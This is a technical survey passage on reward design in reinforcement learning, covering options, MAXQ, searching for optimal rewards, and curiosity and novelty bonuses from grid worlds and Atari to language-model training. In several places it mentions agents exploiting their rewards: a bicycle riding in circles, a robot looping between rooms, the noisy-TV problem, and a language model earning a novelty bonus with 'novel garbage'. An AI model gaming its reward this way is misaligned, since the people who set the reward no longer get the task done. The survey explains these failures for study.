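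An agent that must finish every option it starts may also take a roundabout route. In another experiment, Sutton and colleagues gave an agent seven options, each of which moved it in a straight line to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. They then let the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of switching to another option. It cut corners and needed 474 steps, close to the 425 of the best possible route. They proved that switching whenever another choice has a higher value never makes the policy worse, provided the values are correct. The agent can therefore use options to learn quickly without following them to the end.

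Adding more options may also slow down planning when the starting values are too high, according to a 1998 result by Hauskrecht and others that Sutton and colleagues cite.

### MAXQ and the taxi

In the options method, the upper level has one table of values for the whole task. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, divided the values among the subtasks. His main example is a taxi in a grid of 25 squares, four of which are stops. The taxi must pick up a passenger at one stop and take them to another, or occasionally to the same one. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for delivering the passenger, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place.

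The programmer divides this job into "get the passenger" and "put the passenger down", both of which use a smaller subtask, "navigate to a stop". Each subtask has a stopping condition, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it can use, and a reward given only when it stops. Dietterich usually set this reward to 0 for stopping at the subtask's goal and to a fixed penalty, such as $-100$, for stopping anywhere else.

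MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

In this formula, $i$ is the current subtask and $a$ is the action or smaller subtask it starts next. $V(a,s)$ is the task reward the agent expects while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the task reward it expects between the end of $a$ and the end of $i$. If $a$ is a subtask, the same formula splits $V(a,s)$ again.

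Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger, and the destination is seven squares from there. The trip takes ten actions (one move, a pickup, seven moves and a putdown), so its value is $20 - 10 = 10$. MAXQ gets the same number by adding four parts:

$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{the first move}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{finish navigating}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{finish getting}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{finish the whole job}} = 10$$

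The last part is the 20 for delivery minus the 8 actions that remain after the pickup.

None of these parts includes a subtask reward. If the penalty of $-100$ entered the values that the upper levels use, those levels would no longer maximize the task reward. MAXQ therefore learns two versions of $C$ for each subtask. One includes the subtask reward and determines how the subtask behaves. The levels above use the other, which leaves it out. A shaping reward, by contrast, enters all the agent's values, so it must be potential-based to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

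Splitting the values also lets each subtask ignore information it does not need. The route to a stop is the same whether or not the passenger is in the taxi, so navigation needs 400 values instead of 8,000. Dietterich counts 632 values for the whole taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning. Without these reductions, MAXQ would need 14,000.

For the main experiment, Dietterich made the taxi problem harder. Moves sometimes went sideways, and after the taxi had carried the passenger one square, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed in about 40,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to perform as well, but it kept improving until it reached the best possible policy. MAXQ could not reach that policy because the taxi was slow to respond when the destination changed on the way. Dietterich fixed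 this by gradually letting the agent reconsider its choice after every action, much as Sutton and colleagues had done with landmarks, and MAXQ then reached the best possible policy too.

Without the smaller tables, MAXQ learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, which suggests that its faster learning on the taxi task came mostly from ignoring irrelevant information. A large maze of hallways and obstacles had almost no irrelevant information to ignore, and MAXQ needed 52,043 values there, while ordinary Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. Dietterich found that MAXQ still learned about ten times faster. A likely reason is that the programmer had built knowledge of the maze into the subtasks, which included ways to follow walls and back away from obstacles. Comparisons like this measure the value of that knowledge as well as the value of dividing the reward.

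### The near door and the far door

A hierarchy can rule out the best policy for a task. Dietterich defines two weaker standards that a hierarchical agent might meet. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most task reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Q-learning over a fixed set of options finds a hierarchically optimal policy, while MAXQ finds a recursively optimal one.

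Dietterich explains the difference with a room that has two doors. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, that the near door is 2 steps away and leaves 9 steps to the goal, and that the far door is 4 steps away and leaves 3. The agent has one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal from outside. If the first subtask gives the same reward at either door, the agent takes the near one because it is closer. The whole trip then takes $2 + 9 = 11$ steps, while going through the far door would take $4 + 3 = 7$.

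The 11-step policy is recursively optimal, because each subtask takes its own shortest route, while the 7-step policy is hierarchically optimal. The upper level can't correct the longer route, because it can only start the subtask "leave the room" and can't choose the door. Dietterich's everyday example is a shopper who needs milk and film. The nearest shop is best for the milk alone, but a more distant one sells both.

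The designer can fix the problem by rewarding the two doors differently. If the subtask's reward is $-9$ at the near door and $-3$ at the far door, the totals are $-11$ and $-7$, so the agent chooses the far door. Any rewards work if the far door's is over 2 higher, enough to make up for the longer walk. But to know which door should have the higher reward, the designer needs some idea of the route beyond each one, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

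A bad guess by the designer can cause an arbitrarily large loss of task reward. Suppose entering the square in front of the far door reduces task reward by 1,000, and the designer has set a penalty of 10,000 for using the near door. The subtask's policy will use the far door and lose 1,000 each time, and increasing both numbers increases the loss.

Dietterich also found it easy to make mistakes when defining what counts as finishing a subtask. Suppose the robot can go back through the doors, and the designer ends the second room's subtask when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most squares, so the robot returns to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle similarly rode in circles because it could keep earning reward without arriving. Dietterich's remedy is to count only reaching the goal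 as success in the second room.

### Smaller problems and reusable parts

The robot takes four extra steps, but its subtask does not depend on the goal. Suppose the first room has 20 squares, the robot has three possible moves, and the goal can be in any of 20 places outside. A subtask for leaving the room by any door needs a table of $20 \times 3 = 60$ values. A subtask for leaving by the best door for each goal needs $20 \times 20 \times 3 = 1{,}200$ values, and the robot must gather experience for each goal separately.

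The smaller table also remains useful when the goal moves. Suppose the new goal is 3 steps from the near door and 9 from the far door. With equal subtask rewards at both doors, the agent still takes the near door and reaches the goal in 5 steps, the fewest possible. With the old rewards of $-9$ and $-3$, which were tuned to the original goal and gave the best route to it, the agent still takes the far door and needs 13 steps.

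The same independence allows subtasks to be reused. The taxi learns to navigate once, then uses that skill to fetch passengers and to deliver them. If its route to a stop depended on what it had to do afterwards, it would have to learn to navigate separately for fetching and delivering. Dietterich argues that this reuse usually justifies aiming for recursive optimality first, then relaxing the separation between subtasks where the results are poor.

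One way to relax it is to learn the subtask rewards. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses for the values of the doorways and solves the whole problem. It then replaces the guesses with the values from that solution and solves the problem again. Dean and Lin proved that this process, an early example of an outer loop, reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. But solving the problem repeatedly can take as long as solving it without a hierarchy.

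Dietterich suggests adjusting the rewards during ordinary learning instead. Each time the agent leaves the room, the algorithm would move the subtask reward for that door a little towards the upper level's current estimate of the value of being there. In the two-door example, the rewards would start equal, so the agent would soon learn to leave by the near door. If it sometimes tried the far door, the rewards would drift towards $-9$ and $-3$, and it would switch to the shorter route. Dietterich expects this to take longer than basic MAXQ but to be worthwhile for tasks an agent must solve many times.

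## Choosing the reward by what the agent achieves, 2009 to 2011

Dean and Lin's algorithm adjusted the rewards of the subtasks until the whole agent did well. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) extended this idea to an agent's entire reward function. Most earlier work took the task reward as given and added to it carefully. Singh, Lewis and Barto instead treated the training reward as a free choice, like the learning rate, and scored each choice by the agent's *fitness*, which they measured separately. The term "fitness" comes from evolution, which favours animals that leave more offspring, although animals learn from more immediate rewards, such as food.

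A forerunner of this work was a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which a population evolved its own rewards. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which was inherited and stayed fixed for life, rated the agent's situation with a single number. The action network chose the agent's moves and learned from those ratings, becoming more likely to repeat moves that raised them. Nobody programmed the agents to treat food as good, but agents whose ratings led them to starve left fewer descendants.

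Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. Populations that both evolved and learned survived for 1,075 steps on average, only about 6% longer than the 1,015 steps for those that only learned. Populations that only evolved survived for 837 steps, slightly fewer than the 864 for agents that moved at random.

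Singh and colleagues point out that Ackley and Littman evolved a secondary reward, since the evaluation network acts as a value function. Singh and colleagues search for the primary reward instead, and each agent learns its value function during its lifetime.

### The optimal reward

The definition starts with a particular learning agent $A$, a set $R_A$ of reward functions it could train on, and a distribution $P$ of environments it might face. The *optimal reward* is

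$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,M\rangle}\big[\,\text{fitness}(h)\,\big]$$

To score a candidate reward $r$, the designer draws an environment $M$, runs the agent there for a full lifetime while it learns from $r$, and computes the fitness of the resulting history $h$. The candidate's score is its average fitness over many such lifetimes, and the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness. Finding it is called the *optimal reward problem*.

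Suppose one of the candidates, $r_F$, rewards fitness directly, for example by giving 1 for each meal when fitness is the number of meals. The optimal reward has the highest expected fitness of any candidate, so it does at least as well as $r_F$ on average over $P$. It may still do worse in some environments, and a practical search may not find it.

In the experiments below, fitness is mostly the amount of food an agent eats in its life. This is a *lifetime return*, the total task reward over the agent's training life, including the early part when it is still learning. A reward that leads to a slightly worse final policy can therefore produce higher fitness if the agent learns that policy much sooner.

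In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, food lay in one corner of a 6-by-6 grid and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. In the best one, a hungry agent received $-0.05$ if it was also thirsty and $-0.01$ if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 worked well. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little.

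### Boxes, food and play

The Boxes experiment used a similar grid, divided by walls into four 3-by-3 rooms with gaps between them. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners, giving six possible placements, and stayed there for the agent's whole life. The agent could move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always contained food. After the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 on each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness and left the agent satiated for one step, after which it was hungry again.

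The agent used ordinary Q-learning with a table whose values started near zero. It could observe its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether there was food in its square. The candidate reward functions did not depend on position. Each assigned a number between $-1$ and 1 to each of seven combinations of hunger and box states. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of these functions. For each one, they simulated lives in randomly drawn placements, tried several learning and exploration rates, and kept the best average.

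In the *constant* condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the *step* condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps, but food appeared only in the second half. The table shows the best reward for each condition and the best fitness-based reward, which could have only two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else.

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
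|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

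A box is half-open only immediately after the agent opens it, so those two rows show the reward for opening a box. In the constant condition, this reward is positive, at 0.1 or 0.2. In the step condition, it is still negative, but 0.04 higher than the $-0.05$ the agent gets at any other time while hungry. Opening boxes is therefore the most rewarding thing the agent can do before any food appears. Singh and colleagues call this behaviour play. By playing, the agent learns where the boxes are and how to reach them, so when the food arrives it starts eating at a nearly constant rate.

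The agent with the fitness-based reward gets $-0.01$ on each of the 10,000 steps in the first half, whatever it does, so it cannot learn that a box is more useful than an empty square until the food arrives.

The small negative rewards for hunger also help the agent explore, because they make its near-zero starting values too high. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why a simple fitness-based reward that gave 0 in all hungry states did much worse than the fitness-based rewards in the table.

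The best reward function also gives more reward for eating while both boxes are open, which happens when the agent has recently opened the other box. This encourages the agent to run back and forth between them. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. With some other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

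Researchers disagree about whether running is better than waiting. Singh and colleagues argue that it is, because an open box takes 10 steps on average to close and the average trip between boxes is shorter. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reply that the agent should wait, because the current box has a 0.684 probability of closing before the agent could reach the other one. Neither argument compares meals per step. If moves never fail, a waiting agent eats about once every 12 steps, since opening and eating take two steps and closing takes ten on average. A running agent eats about once every 10 steps if the boxes are 5 steps apart, and once every 17 if they are 15 apart. By this estimate, running is better in three of the six placements and waiting in the other three. A reward that favours running everywhere would therefore get the agent less food than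 waiting would when the boxes are far apart.

### The hidden worm

The second experiment in the longer paper by Singh and colleagues used a different kind of agent, which learned a model of its environment and planned with it. The agent was a bird searching for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors in a 3-by-3 grid. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square.

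The bird's model treated the bird's current view as complete information. The bird had no memory of which corridors it had just checked, and its model predicted worms wherever it had found them before. With a reward only for eating, the bird usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

The researchers then searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently. The best reward they found was

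$$r = 0.147 \times [\text{just ate}] + 0.989 \times \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. With this reward it ate 408.7 worms. The extra term made it visit the corridors systematically even though its model was still wrong.

A potential-based reward could not have produced this improvement. The bird planned fully with its model at every step, and a potential that depends only on the state does not change the best plan. That plan was the problem here, so a useful reward had to keep changing it for the bird's whole life. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the step condition in the Boxes experiment. The effect of a shaping reward fades as the agent learns, so the agent might stop opening boxes before they contained any food.

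### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these gains to the agent's limitations. An agent may plan only a few steps ahead, lack a memory, or use a model that does not fit its environment. Giving it a reward different from the designer's can partly compensate for these limitations. They conjecture that an agent without such limitations would gain nothing from a different reward, because it could already find the best behaviour using the designer's.

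They tested this by letting the bird see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching the worm never required planning more than 8 steps ahead, so a bird that could plan that far already behaved optimally. A bird that planned 0 steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward. The reward for neglected actions helped only between these extremes, where in some cases it helped as much as planning two more steps ahead.

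When they hid the worm again, a bird with the best reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps over a longer run, while a bird that kept track of the corridors it had already checked ate 115. The recency reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

In another test, the middle of the grid contained a dark room of two squares that the agent could not tell apart. According to its model, the agent might enter on one side and come out on the other, so it kept going in and out on the same side. Sorg and colleagues searched for a mixture of rewards for eating, for the size of recent model errors, and for trying rarely taken actions. The best mixture had a large negative weight on model errors, so the agent went around the dark room. It ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for an agent rewarded only for eating. The best agent that always avoided the room ate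 90.3.

They also tried Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. The agent was a Q-learner that divided the arm's positions and speeds into coarse bins. The task reward was $-1$ per step, but the best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. This reward helped at every bin size except the coarsest, and often helped more than choosing a better bin size would have.

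### Faster ways to search

Testing thousands of rewards one by one is slow. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used *genetic programming*, which evolves small computer programs by keeping and varying those that score well. Each program was a reward function, scored by the fitness of agents that learned from it in the grid with food and water. The evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240 because the programs could use any number, not just those on a fixed list. Adding the agent's position as an input gave another small improvement. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

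Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, say that searching for a reward function should be especially useful when an agent may face many different environments, when its environment changes, or when its life is short. The bibliographer W. Langdon notes that their improvement looks slight in an unchanging environment and larger when the environment changes or lives are short.

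An alternative is to calculate how a small change in the reward would affect the task return. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, do this while the agent is acting, without starting a new life for each candidate. Their agent has a model $T$ that predicts the next observation $o'$, and it uses a reward $R_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ to plan $d$ steps ahead:

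$$Q_d(o,a) = R_\theta(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'|o,a)\,\max_b Q_{d-1}(o',b)$$

The recursion starts from $Q_0 = R_\theta$. The agent usually picks the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks others. Changing $\theta$ changes the scores and therefore the policy, so the reward's parameters are also the policy's parameters. The agent can then use a policy gradient to adjust them. After each action, it makes two updates:

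$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|o), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, z$$

Here $r$ is the designer's task reward, and $z$ is a fading record of how the reward parameters influenced recent actions. When the agent gets a worm, the update strengthens the parameters that made those actions more likely. Calculating the gradient requires a recursion much like the one used for planning. Sorg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the parameters converge to a stable point, typically a local optimum.

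The reward can even correct a bad model. For any set of action scores $C(o,a)$, the reward

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'|o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

makes an agent that plans without a depth limit arrive at exactly those scores, however wrong $T$ is. Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a model with no walls between the corridors, and agents at every planning depth still ended up close to the best behaviour. However, learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and the agent that ignored the model altogether learned fastest. A reward flexible enough to correct any model is also little more than a policy in another form, so it has less to offer a different agent.

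With a correct model, which the bird learned as it acted, adjusting the reward helped at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6, the bird could plan a path to any worm in this version of the grid, and adjusting the reward gave no benefit. This agrees with the conjecture about agents without limits.

Dabney and Barto instead calculated the gradient backwards through every learning update of an agent's life, an approach that researchers later applied to neural networks. After 30 lives in the Boxes environment, their method found a reward with a total fitness of 13,833 in tests, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search. In the grid with food and water, it came close to the exhaustive search's result in minutes instead of hours.

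With their Boxes reward, agents learned quickly for some box placements and poorly for others. They ended with a lower average rate of eating, but their early meals more than made up for this in the total, which was what the fitness function measured. A designer who wanted an agent that could cope with every placement would have needed a different fitness function.

The gradient method also runs into the original problem of rare rewards, because an agent that never eats gives it no gradient. Dabney and Barto often had this problem in the grid with food and water, and took small random steps through the space of reward functions until an agent ate.

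### The price of a tailored reward

Testing each of the 54,000 Boxes rewards for one life of 10,000 steps would take 540 million steps, and Singh and colleagues simulated several lives for each reward. The agent that benefits lives for only 10,000 steps. They accept that, with enough time in an unchanging environment, an ordinary Q-learner could find the best policy from a simple reward for eating. The search therefore makes sense when the designer can run it in simulation with little computation and then use the reward for many agents, or when each agent has to do well in a short life. It does not save experience for a single agent that can keep learning. Singh and colleagues wanted to study where useful rewards come from and did not try to make the search efficient.

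A standard textbook by Sutton and Barto advises designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A reward for opening boxes breaks that rule. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, still consider the rule good advice for people who write rewards by hand, and cite the circling bicycle as a warning. A search has the advantage of testing each reward on the final goal before anyone uses it, so a reward that made the agent open boxes and never eat would get a fitness of zero.

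But that test covers only the agent and environments in the search, so the reward may not suit others. Sorg and colleagues found one case of transfer between environments. They gave the reward tuned for the dark room to the same kind of agent in a grid where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps with this reward, versus 80.6 with a reward tuned to the fan and 33.5 with a reward only for eating. Rounding the reward's weights to 0.25, $-1$ and 0.05 worked about as well in both grids. The reward probably transferred because it penalized errors in the agent's model, which occurred in both grids, and did not refer to the dark room itself. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary, and did not test the reward on a different kind of agent.

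## Rewards for novelty and curiosity, 1991 to 2026

The reward for neglected actions helped the bird in the last section because it made up for the bird's poor memory. Other researchers have looked for intrinsic rewards that would help almost any agent on almost any task, mostly by rewarding the agent for finding something new. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the same learning process works for intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, so the designer can keep the learning algorithm and only has to decide how to measure novelty.

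### Rewarding errors and rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) describes agents with a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. His first design rewarded the agent whenever the prediction was wrong. As the model learned a situation, the reward there shrank and the agent moved on to something it could not yet predict. He calls these two effects curiosity and boredom.

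Rewarding prediction error fails when part of the world is random. The model never learns to predict a coin toss, so the agent can keep earning reward by tossing a coin. Researchers now call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which the agent keeps watching a screen of static.

Schmidhuber's repair was to reward the improvement in prediction instead of the error. A second module learns to estimate how large the model's error will be in each situation. If $\hat e$ is that estimate before the agent learns from a step and $\hat e'$ is the estimate afterwards, the reward is

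$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + (\hat e - \hat e')$$

Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp, while a coin lands at random. The model predicts each outcome as a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. If every press moves the lamp's prediction halfway to 1, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, then 0.016. The coin's best prediction is 0.5, so its error stays at 0.25. A reward for error gives at most 0.33 in total for the lamp, however often the agent presses the switch, but 0.25 for every toss of the coin. A reward for improvement gives at most 0.25 in total for the lamp and nothing for the coin.

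Schmidhuber tested the second design in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The experiment had no other task, so it measured only how well the agent learned about its world.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed the same idea for robots, and researchers now call this kind of reward *learning progress*. This reward is harder to use than prediction error because the agent has to compare its errors before and after learning, which takes a lot of computation with large networks. A subject that the model learns very slowly may also look much like noise.

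### Counting screens that never repeat

A simpler measure of novelty is the number of times $N(s)$ that the agent has visited a state $s$. The bonus is often $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, because the agent's uncertainty about a state shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This works in a small maze, but in a video game the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so almost every count is zero.

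Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the current screen and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. If these numbers came from real counts, with $\hat N$ sightings among $\hat n$ screens, they would satisfy

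$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving for the count gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For a screen seen twice among 100 screens, $\rho$ is 0.02 and $\rho'$ is 3/101, so the formula gives 2. A new screen that closely resembles familiar ones has a high pseudo-count because its probability is already fairly high and another sighting hardly changes it. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for something new and 0.005 after 100 sightings.

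The pseudo-count is closely related to learning progress. The more one additional sighting of a screen improves the density model's prediction of that screen, the lower the pseudo-count.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

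### Making prediction error safer

Deepak Pathak and colleagues returned to prediction error in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), but measured it in learned features instead of raw pixels. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts. One network turns each screen $s$ into a list of features $\phi(s)$. A second, the inverse model, guesses the agent's action from the features before and after it. A third, the forward model, uses the current features and the action to predict the next features, $\hat\phi(s')$. The bonus is the forward model's error:

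$$r^{\text{int}} = \|\hat\phi(s') - \phi(s')\|^2$$

Training the inverse model tends to produce features that represent only what the agent's actions affect. Static on a distant television doesn't help identify the action, so the features should leave it out. This probably doesn't protect against randomness that the agent causes itself. If the agent tosses a coin, the coin's movement helps identify the action, so the features may include the coin, and the forward model can't predict how it lands.

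In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed randomness from the prediction problem. Their method, RND, uses a target network $f$ with fixed random weights. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus for a screen is the remaining error, $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2$, which is high for unfamiliar screens and falls as the agent sees more like them.

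The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the second network has a correct output to learn even for a frame of static. New static may still earn a bonus for a while, but randomness no longer keeps the prediction error above a minimum, as it does when the agent has to predict the next frame.

Burda and colleagues also let the bonus return, but not the task return, continue into the next game. If the bonus return ended at "game over", the agent would have a strong reason to avoid risky moves that might lead to new rooms. If the task return continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The two returns therefore needed separate learned values, which the researchers added together to choose actions.

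One agent found 21 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge without access to the game's score. With both the score and a novelty reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. This took 1.97 billion frames, almost 20 times as many as the earlier run that reached 6,600 points.

In 2019, an agent called Go-Explore beat these scores with a different approach. It returns to promising places it has already found, explores from there, and then trains a policy to imitate the best routes. It reached 400,000 points, while finishing the first level is worth about 14,000.

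### The same bonuses on 60 games

These agents differed in their learning algorithms and amount of training as well as in their bonuses. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the bonuses by adding each one to the same agent, Rainbow, a strong variant of Q-learning. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as earlier researchers had, then trained on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The comparison agent had no bonus and took random actions on a small share of steps, which fell to 1%.

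The table gives final scores on the seven games that researchers had classed as the hardest to explore.

| Game | No bonus | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
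| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −1.8 |

Bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but hardly helped even in the other hard games. Across the full set of games, RND scored higher than the agent without a bonus in 25 and lower in 34, often by small margins. Pseudo-counts helped greatly in Seaquest and Tennis but cut the score in Up 'n Down by more than half. When both used the same agent, RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge, so much of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2018 probably came from changes other than the bonus.

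Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether different tuning or longer training would improve the bonuses' results. Tuning them on five easier games did not make them more useful across the whole set of games. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

One likely reason is that Rainbow already provided some of the benefit of the bonuses. It stores past experience and replays surprising steps more often, so it can learn from a rare success without repeatedly returning to the same place. Several of the games counted as hard only because an older, weaker agent had failed at them.

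### What is new to a language model?

Since 2025, researchers have tried similar bonuses when training language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes a solution, and a program checks the final answer. This reward is sparse, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, because the steps before the answer earn nothing. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group average. If every solution is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

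A language model starts with far more knowledge than an Atari agent, but training may narrow the range of solutions it tries. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Ordinary training usually raises pass@1, but for large $k$ the trained model can score lower than the model it started from. In that case, it has become more reliable at solutions it could already find but has lost some of the rarer ones.

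Novelty is harder to define for text than for rooms in a game. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count solutions by turning each into a list of numbers and grouping similar lists into cells. Most solutions landed in the same few cells, so the counts were of little use. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other attempts, including bonuses for rare final answers, RND, and measures of how much solutions differ in meaning.

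Dai and colleagues settled on the model's own surprise. If a solution $o$ to problem $q$ has $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is based on

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so it could not turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. Among correct solutions, the unusual ones earn most. Among wrong ones, those the model was most confident in get the largest penalty.

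They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The average score was 50.6% with the bonus and 48.2% without it. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The model with the bonus improved more slowly at first and overtook the other later.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compared solutions by the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They averaged these into one vector $h_i$ per solution and paid

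$$b_i = h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group's vectors point in, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps it invertible. With $\lambda = 1$, if seven solutions have the vector $(1,0)$ and one has $(0,1)$, each of the seven earns 1/8 and the eighth earns 1/2.

On the 2024 AIME, a model trained with this bonus did as well in 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO did in 256. It also avoided most of the usual drop in performance at large $k$, with a limited drop at small $k$.

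The measure depends on the model having useful hidden states. Tuyls and colleagues also tested it without training, using it to pick varied solutions from a large pool. It helped strong models most and sometimes hurt the weakest. It did not help when they made the model's word choices much more random, probably because incoherent text looks novel but is no more likely to be right.

One safeguard is to give the bonus only for correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) does this, comparing each correct solution with a memory of earlier solutions to the same problem. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) applies the same restriction to an RND bonus on hidden states. Giving the bonus for every answer had made training unstable, because the model could get it with "novel garbage".

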